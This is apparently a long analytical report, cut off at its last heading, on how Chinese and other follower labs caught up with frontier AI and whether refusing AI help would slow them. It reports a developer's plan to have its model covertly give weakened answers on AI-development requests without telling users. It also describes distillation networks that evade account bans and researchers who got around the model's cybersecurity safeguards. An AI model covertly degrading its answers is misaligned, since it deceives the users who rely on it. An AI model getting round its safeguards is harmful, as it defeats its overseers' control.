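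Some companies seem to have caught up with even less of a head start. Willison (2025) quotes Lambert's observation that some Chinese labs "literally started their foundation model effort after DeepSeek", and that many Chinese companies took only six months to reach roughly the level of the best open models. Meituan, best known for food delivery, has built a 560-billion-parameter model. CAISI (2025) also saw a growing number of Chinese developers at the open-weight frontier. These companies were catching up with models whose designers had published much of how they worked, which is a lot easier than matching the best closed models.

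### Hiring for ability

A follower can get tacit knowledge by hiring someone who has it. Helen Toner, who runs a policy research centre at Georgetown University and used to sit on OpenAI's board, said in her *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) that researchers who change jobs often carry valuable methods between companies and countries. Many of these methods are secrets that fit in a sentence or two. A new employee can explain those in an afternoon and can also pass on habits that take longer to learn. Outsiders can't tell which of the two helped the follower catch up.

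Higher pay mostly draws experienced people to the leading labs. Ho estimates that junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, against $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. The American salaries are still about twice as high when adjusted for the cost of living. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Some people move the other way, as when OpenAI staff left for France's Mistral, and a few may be enough to bring a lab the expertise it needs. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and did research with Google's AI team before starting the company in China. The heads of South Africa's nuclear laboratories had similarly trained at Argonne.

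The more surprising evidence comes from job advertisements. *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026) covers six companies in June 2026: DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Z.ai, ByteDance and Alibaba. Their technical postings required 1.6 years of experience on average, compared with 5.5 at American labs. Nearly 20% of the open engineering jobs were for campus recruits. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, has said the firm "hires on ability, not experience".

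The real difference is probably smaller. The 1.6-year average counts some postings with no stated requirement as zero, and among postings that give a number, the Chinese average rises to 3.4 years. The Chinese government also presses universities to place their graduates through campus recruitment. And companies advertise the minimum experience they will accept, which may be well below what the people they hire have.

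Even so, hiring these people would be strange if tacit knowledge came only from years at a leading lab. It makes more sense if a lab needs a core of people who know how to train models and can teach the rest. By June 2026 all six companies had such a core, because they had been training models for years. The postings suggest that a follower can train its own experts once it has a few, but they don't show how the first few learned.

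Some job postings do ask for experience that is hard to get. ByteDance wanted someone to get models running efficiently on Chinese chips such as Huawei's Ascend, and gave priority to people who had worked on large-scale training. Few people have done much of this work on those chips, so less has been written about it.

Location may also help newcomers learn. Of the postings that named a place, 93% were in Beijing, Hangzhou or Shanghai. Chinese AI companies poach each other's staff, and engineers in these cities can change employers without moving. The laser builders, by contrast, had to cross an ocean for some of their visits.

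### Copying from the open record

Followers acquired much of the know-how without hiring. Ho describes a small team of academics who nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release and with limited public information. After OpenAI released o1, several labs built reasoning models within months, some with several times less training compute. Once followers know that something works, they know where to spend their effort, as did the countries that built atomic bombs after 1945.

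Open releases let many labs benefit from one company's skill. AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs* cites people in the Chinese AI industry who said that DeepSeek supplies a nearly frontier-level base model and other labs close the remaining gap through post-training. A lab that starts from DeepSeek's base model can skip the largest training run, where experience probably matters most. This explanation doesn't apply to every lab, since Moonshot trained Kimi K3 at almost twice the size of DeepSeek's V4.

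Copying has limits too. MiniMax and Z.ai wouldn't need to use so much of their compute for experiments if they could learn everything from papers and leaked secrets. Ho notes that even a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leader would have advanced further by then.

### How much did distillation help?

Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. Companies routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model in violation of the competitor's terms of service.

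Distilling a model is different from asking it for engineering help. In distillation, the stronger model's answers become training data for the weaker one, and the lab's engineers may learn very little from them. When an engineer asks an assistant why a run has slowed down, the answer helps the engineer and isn't used to train the new model. A lab could therefore distil heavily and still not know how to find a hidden fault in its software. Some uses are harder to classify. Anthropic, which develops Claude, said that DeepSeek had used the model to grade answers for reinforcement learning. This would pass some of Claude's judgement to the new model without teaching it to anyone at DeepSeek.

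On 12 February 2026, OpenAI accused Chinese competitors of distilling its models, and Anthropic made a similar accusation on 23 February, according to Jamestown's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 accounts. It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek.

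Elbaum thinks distillation is a major driver of China's progress. The United States has roughly three quarters of the world's high-end AI computing power and China about 15%, so in Elbaum's view Chinese labs didn't have enough to discover frontier capabilities by trial and error. Ruling that out still leaves other explanations, including published research, poached staff and rented chips. Elbaum also cites a 2023 Stanford project that produced a capable chatbot for $600. It cost so little because the students started with a model that Meta had already pretrained.

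Toner told the Senate that distillation clearly helps but was unlikely to be "the sole—or even primary—factor" in Chinese companies' ability to follow so quickly. She pointed out that a lab can use distillation only as one part of a longer training process.

Lambert is even more doubtful. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, he calls the effect of DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible. He estimates that MiniMax and Moonshot together could have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, a substantial amount compared with the 20 billion in a similar dataset for Olmo 3. But adding a stronger model's answers to the training data sometimes makes the model being trained worse, and working out how to use those answers is a research problem. The best models also need large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts.

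Beren Millidge agrees on that last point in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026). Zyphra, where Millidge works, also distils, mainly because it is much cheaper than paying human experts to write examples. Millidge says the distilled data mostly gives a model a starting point, and that the big gains come later, from reinforcement learning.

Ho guesses, from rather thin evidence, that distillation could reduce the compute a follower needs several-fold. That would help a lot, but it wouldn't make up for a tenfold shortage.

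A comparison between Chinese companies also counts against the strongest claims. Interconnect, a separate newsletter, argues that independent labs rely on distillation because they have few users to learn from, while labs inside big technology companies have plenty of their own data. Anthropic's February accusations didn't include Alibaba, yet in April 2026 Alibaba and Moonshot released models on the same day that scored within two points of each other on Epoch AI's index. Alibaba may have distilled without anyone noticing, so the comparison is only suggestive.

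The best evidence that distillation matters is from November. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that Z.ai had fallen behind schedule on its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, and that one person familiar with the matter partly blamed better safeguards against distillation. That explanation comes from a single anonymous source, and new American limits on overseas computing could delay the model further. The same article says that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses its overseas computing, which suggests that it does more than copy other models' answers.

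If Toner and Lambert are roughly right, distillation saved followers some compute and some work on data, but they still had to run the training themselves, so their success is some evidence of their skill.

### Did AI assistants supply the skill?

Help from AI assistants can't explain how the earlier labs caught up. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and xAI released Grok 4 that July. In METR's trial from the first half of 2025, AI tools made experienced developers slower. Staff at these companies must have learned to train large models mainly from each other, from published work and from their own experiments.

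The later cases are less clear. Moonshot's engineers could have used capable coding agents while building Kimi K3, and Meta's could have used them on Muse Spark, but neither company has published figures like OpenAI's on how much the agents did. Moonshot was already making models close to the frontier in 2025, though, so at most the agents sped up an experienced team.

Assistants might even widen the gap. In April 2026, Ho thought leading labs' gains from using AI in their own research were "maybe noticeable but not game-changing", but expected this to change within a few years.

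### Who is missing from the record?

Well-funded followers acquired most of the necessary skill within two or three years, and most of them did it before AI assistants were much use. They resemble Kemp's centrifuge builders in this, but the AI companies' achievement is more impressive because the frontier kept advancing while they caught up.

None of the labs that caught up has taken a lasting lead, and all the models at the frontier of Epoch AI's index from 2023 onwards were American. The remaining gap could come from tacit knowledge, but a shortage of chips would produce the same pattern. Ho thinks compute is the biggest factor. Tang Jie of Z.ai has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening.

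Amazon's experience suggests that resources alone don't determine how quickly a lab catches up. Amazon has far more money and chips than Moonshot, yet EconoTimes reports that its Ergo model took 177 days to match Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, almost twice Moonshot's 93 days on the same index. But Amazon may have cared more about making a cheap model than a leading one, and the two companies may not have been matching the same rival.

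The bigger problem is that people notice the companies that succeed. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes a changing group of dozens of strong Chinese developers, but nobody keeps a list of those that bought chips, trained a disappointing model and quietly gave up. The companies that got close also all had excellent universities to recruit from, founders or research leaders who already understood machine learning, and offices in cities full of people doing similar jobs.

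We can infer little from the labs that caught up about a state or company that has the chips and the money but can't attract strong machine-learning graduates. Saudi Arabia or a large mining company could probably afford a data centre, but neither can count on hundreds of these graduates applying for jobs each year. An assistant would have to replace much more expertise for them than it did for Moonshot, and no company in that position has yet got close to the frontier.

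## What happened when a developer restricted help with building frontier models?

A company that couldn't hire experienced people would depend heavily on its AI assistant, and therefore on what the seller allowed the assistant to do. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the most capable model it had made generally available, and limited how much the model would help customers build their own frontier models.

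The release also came with limits on other subjects. In the launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic said that a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, would respond to questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and to attempts at distillation. This would happen in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and users would see a notice each time.

Anthropic disclosed the limit on help with AI development in one paragraph of a 319-page system card. The limit covered requests such as building pretraining pipelines (the software that prepares data and trains a model on it), setting up the systems that spread training across many chips, and designing AI chips. The faults the SmolLM3 team found were in software of the first two kinds.

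Anthropic would not tell users about this limit. Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would make the answers less useful, for example by changing the request before the model processed it or by adjusting the model itself. In the original paragraph, which Willison reproduced, the company estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

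Despite those small figures, the limit could have been a serious problem for the organisations concerned. If they sent as much traffic as the average customer, it would have affected about 30% of their requests. They probably sent more, which would make the share smaller.

### From a hidden limit to a visible one

Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that researchers and developers began objecting within hours. Most of the anger was about the secrecy, because a customer could ask for help, get a deliberately weakened answer and never find out.

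Anthropic backed down within two days. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson told Fortune, and the company apologised. By 11 June it had revised the system card. In its apps, a weaker model, Opus 4.8, now answers flagged requests, and the user gets a notice. Customers who connect their own software to the stronger model get a refusal with a reason, and can choose to have a weaker model answer instead.

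Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, quoted Anthropic's explanation that it hid the safeguard because it wanted to release the model quickly. According to the company, people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be more robust, which takes time. A hidden one can be narrower and catch fewer innocent requests.

Anthropic warned that after the reversal, users might see more false alarms while it refined the new system. It also removed the 0.03% estimate from the card. That estimate described the hidden version, so it may well be too low for the visible one.

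Mowshowitz thought the trade was clearly worth making, and would rather have a visible limit that applied ten times as often than a hidden one. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, he argued that the number of people a hidden limit affects matters less than the number who worry about it, because anyone who got an odd answer about machine learning could suspect sabotage, even if the limit had never applied to them.

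He is probably right, and the problem would be worse for the less experienced teams that need an assistant most, since they would find it harder to spot a weakened answer.

### Anthropic's reason

Anthropic wrote in the system card that it worried about speeding up AI development as a whole, though it was unsure how severe the risks were. It was particularly concerned about "accelerating other AI developers in building powerful AI systems that pose similar risks", possibly without comparable safeguards.

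That wording came from section 6.1, "Acceleration dynamics", of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February. In the report, Anthropic judged the risks from its models to be low in each area it gave priority, but called acceleration a "difficult-to-analyze caveat" to that judgement. The company had raised the concern four months before the release, so it is less likely to have invented the reason to defend an unpopular rule.

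This argument requires only that the model make other developers faster, including those with plenty of experts, whereas the nonproliferation case for withholding help depends on the model replacing skill that a follower lab lacks.

The restriction also doesn't fully match Anthropic's stated reason for it. Anthropic was concerned about developers with weaker safeguards, but the limit depended on what a customer asked for, so it could affect a careful developer as easily as a reckless one. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic later clarified that it was mainly targeting foreign adversaries, who can ignore its terms of service and get around an account ban. A limit built into the product at least applies to customers who ignore the terms.

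Mowshowitz also noticed that Anthropic had concluded the model fell short of its threshold for dangerously accelerating research, yet considered it useful enough to keep away from rivals. Both judgements can be correct, because the threshold is very high and a model well short of it can still save a rival months of work.

### Safety measure or market protection?

Nathan Lambert, who builds open models and writes about the industry, made the fullest case against the original policy in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. He accepted that Anthropic was entitled to limit help with cybersecurity and biology, and called its open approach there consistent. He objected that AI research got different treatment, and asked why, if safety was the reason, it didn't have a visible classifier (an automated filter that flags certain requests) too. The inconsistency made the policy look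 to him like an attempt to entrench Anthropic's lead.

Anthropic then added roughly the classifier Lambert had asked for. In a note on his article, he credited the company with quickly addressing a key concern, but said it had not fully repaired the trust it had broken. The change also did not address his broader objection. He thinks no private company will end up in sole control of such a powerful technology, and that an open ecosystem would be much safer than one in which the leader treats everyone else as an opponent.

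Willison, a software developer, was more sceptical of Anthropic's reason for the limit. Anthropic had pointed to models that speed up their own development, which he said felt "pretty science-fiction". After the reversal he welcomed the end of the secrecy but wanted Anthropic to drop this whole category of refusals. His doubt about Anthropic's reason looks weaker by the end of 2026, given METR's estimate of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own work.

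Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, thought the policy had damaged the cause of AI safety. Goldman quotes him as saying that "secret sabotage" greatly strengthened the argument that labs use safety as an excuse for monopoly. But Ball objected mostly to the method. Mowshowitz reports that after the reversal Ball thought Anthropic had quickly done the right thing, and that he considered its other new safeguards crude but basically necessary.

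Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, made a more lasting objection. He argued that Anthropic was letting itself use its best model for frontier research while hindering others who tried, so the frontier would keep advancing and the imbalance of power would grow. This is a good reply to Anthropic's concern about the overall pace of AI, because a limit on customers can slow only the developers behind the leader. Someone who worries mainly about the number of developers at the frontier might still want the limit.

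Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was probably acting both out of concern for safety and to protect its business, and that either was a legitimate reason to stop others from using its model to build a competitor. He would have preferred that the company ban accounts, remove people from Fable 5 or approve customers in advance rather than quietly weaken the model's answers.

Anthropic's own documents make the motives hard to separate. In one heading of the revised system card, Anthropic calls the original limits "our competitive use safeguards". In its February report, it argued that being a frontier company lets it make safety practices cheaper, show other developers that they work, and advise governments with more credibility, though it added that it doesn't want to keep this position at all costs. But a company that believes its lead is good for safety will tend to see protecting that lead as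 a safety measure, and outsiders can't tell from the restriction alone whether safety or competition mattered more.

### Who else might get caught?

Some critics worried more about everyone else who works with AI than about rival labs. Behnam Neyshabur, a former co-lead of Anthropic's project to build an AI scientist, imagined the model refusing to help with AI for cancer, or becoming "a bit dumb" on the AI part of Alzheimer's research. Goldman also quotes his view that concentrating these abilities slows science and is bad for humanity on balance.

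Anthropic says its classifiers target the development of frontier language models and should not affect the vast majority of AI research. For example, a hospital that trains a model to read scans isn't building a frontier system, so the limit shouldn't apply to its work.

The harder cases are people who do similar work on a much smaller scale. A graduate student splitting a small model across 48 chips will ask many of the same questions as an engineer at a large lab, and so will the teams behind open models such as Olmo and Marin. Lambert said he couldn't trust the best available model in his own field, even though he had entered that field to help the transition to powerful AI go well. These people also publish logbooks and recipes, so if the limit did hold them back, less of this information would become public, in addition to the effect on the intended targets.

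Nobody has published figures on how often the visible version stops such people. Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic the month before, called Fable 5's safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch". His comment is some evidence of false alarms, but he wasn't referring specifically to the limit on AI development.

### Terms against competing models

Using Claude to develop competing models already broke Anthropic's terms of service. Such rules are common. As of 2025, OpenAI's terms barred customers from using its models' output to develop competing models, and Google's terms for the Gemini API barred using the service for the same purpose.

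A contract term can cover a lot of activity, but the company has to discover a breach and act on it, and suing a customer in another country may be hopeless. A classifier acts immediately and treats honest and dishonest customers alike. However, it evaluates only the request, while a company enforcing a contract can ask what the customer was building and why. Anthropic's new limit was narrower than its contract because it specifically targeted frontier development, but customers could no longer break the rule just by ignoring it.

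It isn't publicly clear whether OpenAI or Google puts a similar technical limit on help with training frontier models. It is also unclear whether Anthropic kept its June policy in the same form, or at all, in Fable 5.2, which it released in November. Anthropic has changed safeguards between versions before. In the card for Fable 5.1, the September model, it wrote that the cybersecurity safeguards would block the same risky exchanges as before but allow some searching for software flaws.

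### The export order of 12 June

The day after Anthropic revised the card, the US government ordered the company to stop all foreigners from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the version of the same model with fewer safeguards. Nothing public suggests that the order had anything to do with help in building AI.

Anthropic received the order at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order covered every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own non-citizen employees (Fortune, 2026). A US official confirmed that it came in a letter from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic couldn't reliably check customers' nationality as they used the models, so it switched both off for everyone.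 Its other models stayed available.

The letter didn't explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company later attributed the discovery to researchers at Amazon, who had got the model to identify some software vulnerabilities. Anthropic said that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that it had trained a new classifier to block the behaviour, although this meant flagging more harmless coding requests. The government hadn't published its order, so this account of its motive comes mostly from Anthropic, which was subject to the order.

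Access came back in stages:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 June | Commerce issues the order, and Anthropic switches off both models |
| 26 June | Commerce approves access to Mythos 5 for a group of US organisations |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns for users around the world |

Commerce attached conditions. DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, reported that Anthropic agreed, among other things, to proactively look for security risks and address them. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) described the result as a fragile truce.

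The legal basis for the directive was probably the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). The law lets the Commerce Department tell a company in a private letter that it needs a licence for an activity that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department has often sent such letters to firms that sell chips and chip-making equipment to China. The letter to Anthropic was unprecedented in its breadth because it applied to all foreigners everywhere instead of to particular buyers.

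The government kept Fable 5 from all customers for 18 days, including any who might have used it to build a frontier model. Anthropic's own limit was far narrower, and flagged users could still use Opus 4.8.

### Are a model's answers exports?

The June order controlled access to whole models. US export law can also apply to a single answer, as Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* explains. The State Department controls technical data about military items, and the Commerce Department controls technology for "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. Both sets of rules depend on what the information is for, so they apply equally whether an engineer or an AI model wrote it.

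The Law Reform Institute asked models from four leading American developers straightforward questions about several kinds of military equipment. Every model produced information that would probably count as controlled in at least one category. The institute didn't build anything to check whether the answers were correct, so the test shows only that models can produce this kind of material.

Just Security argues that the exporter of a closed model is most plausibly the company that runs it, because that company decides who gets access and which safeguards to use. Civil liability for breaking the export rules is strict, so a developer could be liable even if a user tricked the model.

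Published information is exempt, which covers a lot of what models output. But a model can combine scattered facts into something that nobody has published, and giving an answer to one customer doesn't publish it. The exemption is therefore most likely to apply when a model repeats published information, and much less likely to apply if it gives a user know-how that experts have never written down.

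The rules also depend on who is asking. A developer might need no licence to share information with a Canadian in Canada, need one to share it with a South African living in the United States, and be forbidden to send it to a Russian in Russia. (Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country counts as a "deemed export".) A chatbot usually can't verify a user's nationality or location. Just Security concludes that developers can't reliably check each answer, can't block every controlled subject without making their models much less useful, and risk breaking the law if they do nothing. It says neither department has given them authoritative guidance. Anthropic faced a simpler version of the problem in June, when it had to sort customers only by nationality, and it still ended up blocking all of them.

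These rules probably don't cover most help with training a model. They apply to information about controlled items, and ordinary advice about data or a slow training run isn't obviously that kind of information. The Biden administration proposed controls on the weights of advanced models in January 2025, which might have changed this, but the Trump administration announced in May that it would rescind the rule. Help with designing advanced AI chips is more likely to be covered, because the United States already restricts exports of those chips.

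A government that wanted to restrict help with training models could copy the June order and control access to a whole model instead of classifying each answer. But if Just Security is right about the legal basis, Commerce would have to connect that help to weapons of mass destruction or find another legal authority.

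## Would withholding AI help slow the spread of frontier AI?

Suppose a government finds the legal authority to restrict help with training models, or the companies that sell this help decide to refuse it themselves. Developers do treat the spread of powerful models as a danger. Google DeepMind's description of the risks from models that speed up AI research includes the "unsafe attainment or proliferation of other powerful AI models", as *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) notes. But refusing help would slow the spread much only under four conditions:

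1. A lack of skill is what holds the follower back.
2. The withheld model is much better than the best one the follower can still use.
3. The leading developers all refuse.
4. They can tell forbidden requests from ordinary ones.

### Who lacks only the skill?

A small group can't pay for a frontier training run, so the danger is that it might misuse a finished model. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* reviews measures, including monitoring and access control, to stop non-state actors from using models for weapons or cyberattacks. Refusing to help people build pretraining software would add almost no protection beyond those measures.

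An AI assistant's refusal to help might slow DeepSeek or Moonshot down, but their staff would still have the skills they've already learned. China may also turn to theft. In testimony to a US commission on China, Lohn (2026) listed model weights, algorithms, chips and "tacit knowledge for training" among the things China may want to steal. If China got the weights, it would have the assistant without the seller's external filters.

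That leaves companies and middling states that have chips but few experts. Refusing to help the badly organised ones would cause no delay if their projects were going to fail anyway. Others have engineers who would learn by practice, as the centrifuge builders Kemp described did.

Withholding AI help would work best against a well-run, well-funded organisation with hardly any experts, and there may not be many of these. Such an organisation would also almost certainly need American-designed chips, so a government worried about it could block its access to them instead.

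### How much time could a refusal buy?

This example uses invented numbers. A follower lab has a project that would take 24 months without AI. Execution takes 60% of that time. The other 40% goes to judgement and waiting for training runs to finish.

| Help available | Execution (months) | Judgement and waiting (months) | Whole project (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 14.4 | 9.6 | 24 |
| Free model that makes execution 3 times as fast | 4.8 | 9.6 | 14.4 |
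| Withheld model that makes execution 4 times as fast | 3.6 | 9.6 | 13.2 |
| Withheld model that also halves judgement and waiting | 3.6 | 4.8 | 8.4 |

Withholding the model delays the lab by 10.8 months if the lab has no substitute, but by only 1.2 months if it can use the free model instead. The delay is shorter in the second case because the withheld model, though just as useful, is a smaller improvement over the alternative.

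For execution alone, the delay from withholding the better model is E × (1/f − 1/w), where E is the months of execution without AI, f is the speed-up from the free model and w is the speed-up from the withheld one. The delay shrinks as both models improve, even if the withheld model keeps the same proportional lead, because less execution time is left to save. If f rose from 3 to 9 and w from 4 to 12, the delay would be only 0.4 months.

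Withholding a model would cause a much longer delay if the model also helped with judgement. In the last row of the table, the refusal adds six months, 4.8 of which come from judgement and waiting. Evidence from inside the leading labs suggests that their models still help much more with execution than with judgement, so the 1.2-month case is probably closer to the present, though that could change quickly.

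The delay also has an upper limit. Suppose freely available models always trail the withheld ones by eight months, and the follower wants to reach a fixed level of capability. If it waited eight months to start, it would have help at every stage as good as it would have had without the refusal, so it would finish at most eight months late. Working during those eight months would shorten the delay.

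In the example, suppose the lab started with no AI and got an equally good free model after eight months. If execution and judgement were mixed evenly through the project, it would finish in 16.8 months. That is a delay of 3.6 months, compared with 10.8 months if it never got AI help.

Open-weight models trail the leading models by roughly four to eight months overall, so withholding AI help probably can't delay a lab by more than that. That gap might widen, though, because some of the companies that make open-weight models would also be refused help. And even a short delay could leave a lab well behind if it is aiming for the frontier rather than a fixed level of capability, since the frontier could move a long way in that time.

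### If only one company refuses

The four-to-eight-month limit is for a follower that has to fall back on an open-weight model. If only Anthropic refuses, the follower can switch to OpenAI or Google, whose best models are seldom far behind Anthropic's and sometimes ahead. The delay would then be close to zero, and Anthropic would lose the customer.

Even companies that wanted to act together would have trouble doing so. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington security think tank CNAS, describes the problem for distillation, and much of it applies to engineering help too. A customer can reach the same OpenAI model through OpenAI, Microsoft or Amazon, and each company sees only part of what the customer is doing. Amazon's cloud service promises customers that it won't share their inputs with the companies that make the models. Other services route each request to whichever model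 offers the best price or performance and switch to another if one is unavailable, so their customers can get a substitute automatically.

Model developers don't want to help their competitors, but cloud providers make money by offering as many good models as possible, including models from DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot.

Antitrust law is another obstacle. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an innovation policy think tank, wants American regulators to confirm that AI companies may share information about distillation campaigns, as regulators did for information about cybersecurity threats in 2014. It also wants Congress to strengthen a bill on the subject. The current draft would let a company raise its antitrust protection only as a defence after being sued, probably after a lot of expensive document-gathering. IFP thinks this could deter companies from using it.

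An agreement among the biggest sellers to refuse help to anyone who might compete with them seems much closer to what antitrust law exists to prevent than sharing warnings does. The sellers would probably need a government to require the agreement, or at least explicitly approve it.

### Telling a frontier lab from a travel company

Ordinary software companies now do work that only AI labs used to do. When Fable 5 came out, Jonathon Ready, who runs a small travel site, noted that he had trained his own software for ranking search results. He also adapts CLIP, a model that links images and text. He wrote that models like CLIP were frontier research projects five years earlier.

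So a filter based on subject will catch more ordinary businesses every year unless the seller keeps updating it. And some of the help a frontier lab needs doesn't look like AI research. One of the faults in the SmolLM3 run came from a shared storage system that was running out of space. An engineer could have asked about slow disk reads without mentioning a language model, and an online shop might ask the same question.

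Even a good filter would produce many false alarms, because so few requests concern frontier development. Suppose three in every 10,000 do, about the share of traffic that Anthropic first expected its limit to affect. A filter that caught all of them but wrongly flagged 1% of other requests would block more than 30 unrelated requests for every relevant one.

Distillation should be easier to spot than an engineer getting help with a training run. It takes a huge number of requests, often built from the same template, while the engineer might have a few dozen ordinary conversations. Yet companies still struggle to stop distillation. According to CNAS, one network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, and the people behind such networks replaced each disabled account immediately. When Anthropic released a model in the middle of MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its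 traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

The number of chips a customer is using would be a better clue that it is building a frontier model than the subject of its questions. A model working as an agent inside the customer's systems can often detect this. But the seller would then have to inspect its customers' private work more closely, which would be hard to get businesses to accept.

### What happens as costs fall

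The discussion so far has assumed that the follower's costs are fixed. In Sytsma's economic framework, published by RAND in August 2026, those costs keep falling, so more actors find a capability worth acquiring. The authorities running the controls will tolerate only some of these actors and have to stop the rest. As the number they have to stop grows, the cost of enforcement rises and may eventually exceed what they can sustain.

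Controls that raise the cost of a capability change the decision only for actors who find it just about worth the price. The effect on them is easy to calculate if costs fall at a steady rate. CNAS projected in an older report that the cost of training a model to a given level would fall about 1,000-fold in five years, or roughly fourfold a year.

If the cost of a capability falls fourfold each year, a company willing to pay up to $250 million for one that costs $1 billion today can afford it in a year. If controls doubled the cost, the company would wait another six months. If withholding AI help added 10% to the cost, it would wait another 25 days.

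When costs fall this quickly, a control has to raise them a lot to cause much delay. That holds even if the 10% guess and the old projection are wrong.

Sytsma argues that governments can extend the time by choosing enforcement methods whose costs rise slowly as the number of actors grows. Automatic filters do fairly well by this measure because a seller can run the same filter on every customer, while lawsuits and inspections deal with offenders one at a time. However, the number of false alarms would grow with the number of customers.

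The downstream safeguards he recommends would focus on the inputs that turn a capability into a particular harm, because those inputs may stay scarce after the models have become common. In biology, for example, IFP wants Congress to require companies that sell custom DNA to screen their customers and orders. Screening would still be useful even if every would-be attacker had an excellent model.

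The framework describes how a fixed capability spreads, not how new developers reach the frontier. The older CNAS report projected that rising costs would leave only a few companies at the frontier even as existing capabilities spread rapidly. Both could easily be true for years. A government would find it much harder to control who can match a 2026 model than who has the best model in 2030.

### Chips, weights and staff

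Export controls on chips are the obvious comparison. IFP credits them with giving the United States about ten times as much AI computing power as China, and says this produces a lead of about eight months. It thinks tighter controls could raise the computing advantage to well above a hundredfold, which would add several months to the lead. IFP also cites an American industry estimate that stopping unauthorised distillation could add another seven months. In the best case, the lead might grow to more than two years.

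These figures may be too high. The first attributes the whole lead to chips, although talent and data presumably matter too. American AI companies have an interest in a large estimate for distillation, and Toner and Lambert both doubt that distillation matters so much. But even half of IFP's figure for chips would be several times the 1.2 months in the example.

Chips are easier to control than AI help because they are physical objects. Sellers can count them, buyers can't copy them, and nobody has to judge the intent behind a customer's question. Denying chips also makes other kinds of help less useful, since a lab without enough chips can't run the experiments an assistant suggests. IFP similarly argues that denying chips makes distillation less useful, because a small model benefits less from a large teacher.

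Even so, the controls have large gaps. IFP estimates that the United States has a 50- to 100-fold advantage in producing AI computing power, but only about a tenfold advantage in access to it. It attributes the difference to approved sales, smuggling, foreign factories that may be producing for Chinese front companies, and cloud services that rent out American chips. The White House says that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Nvidia's most advanced chips through a cloud service in Thailand. Governments will probably have even more trouble controlling advice than keeping track of machines that weigh over a tonne.

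Refusing help can only slow the spread of frontier AI if labs also protect their model weights. IFP says that well-resourced state-backed groups can already steal weights, and that a foreign government with a stolen model could use it to automate its own AI research. Turning away customers wouldn't slow such a government. IFP cites a RAND estimate that a highly secure data centre for running models would cost $37–50 million as a proof of concept and $277–345 million at full size. The full-size version would cost at most about 1% of the $35 billion spent on the largest AI data centre, although the estimate doesn't cover securing the rest of a lab's work.

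Staff are harder to control than either. A researcher who moves to a follower lab brings facts and also the judgement that today's assistants mostly can't supply. But a free country can't easily stop people from changing jobs, and nobody seems to have published an estimate of how much delay that would cause. An AI company's refusal to help is at least legal, cheap and quick to reverse.

### The help that labs already withhold

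Labs already withhold a lot of AI help from everyone else by using their best models internally before releasing them. Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public* measures this at Anthropic using a chart from METR's report. From late February to late September 2026, the best model available to most employees was ahead of the best public model by an average of about five points on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Accounting for the weeks when Fable 5 was unavailable raises the average gap to 5.4 points.

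This kind of withholding avoids most of the problems with a filter. The company doesn't have to classify any requests, and customers can't get around the restriction by rephrasing a question. It also adds to the follower's disadvantage, since a follower gets the public model at best. A filter on the public model affects only the help that a follower can still get from it.

Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, expects the gap between labs' internal and released models to grow. Releasing a model takes a lot of work that doesn't advance a lab's own research, such as building safeguards and dealing with lawyers and cloud partners. Patel also thinks a company that expects to reach superintelligence first will care less about revenue from its current models.

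Withholding AI help might be a fairly effective way to slow followers down. But it also slows everyone else, including hospitals, universities and the people who are supposed to check on the labs. It doesn't slow the lab that keeps the model, which is why Patel and Brinton want to stop the practice.

### What refusing would cost

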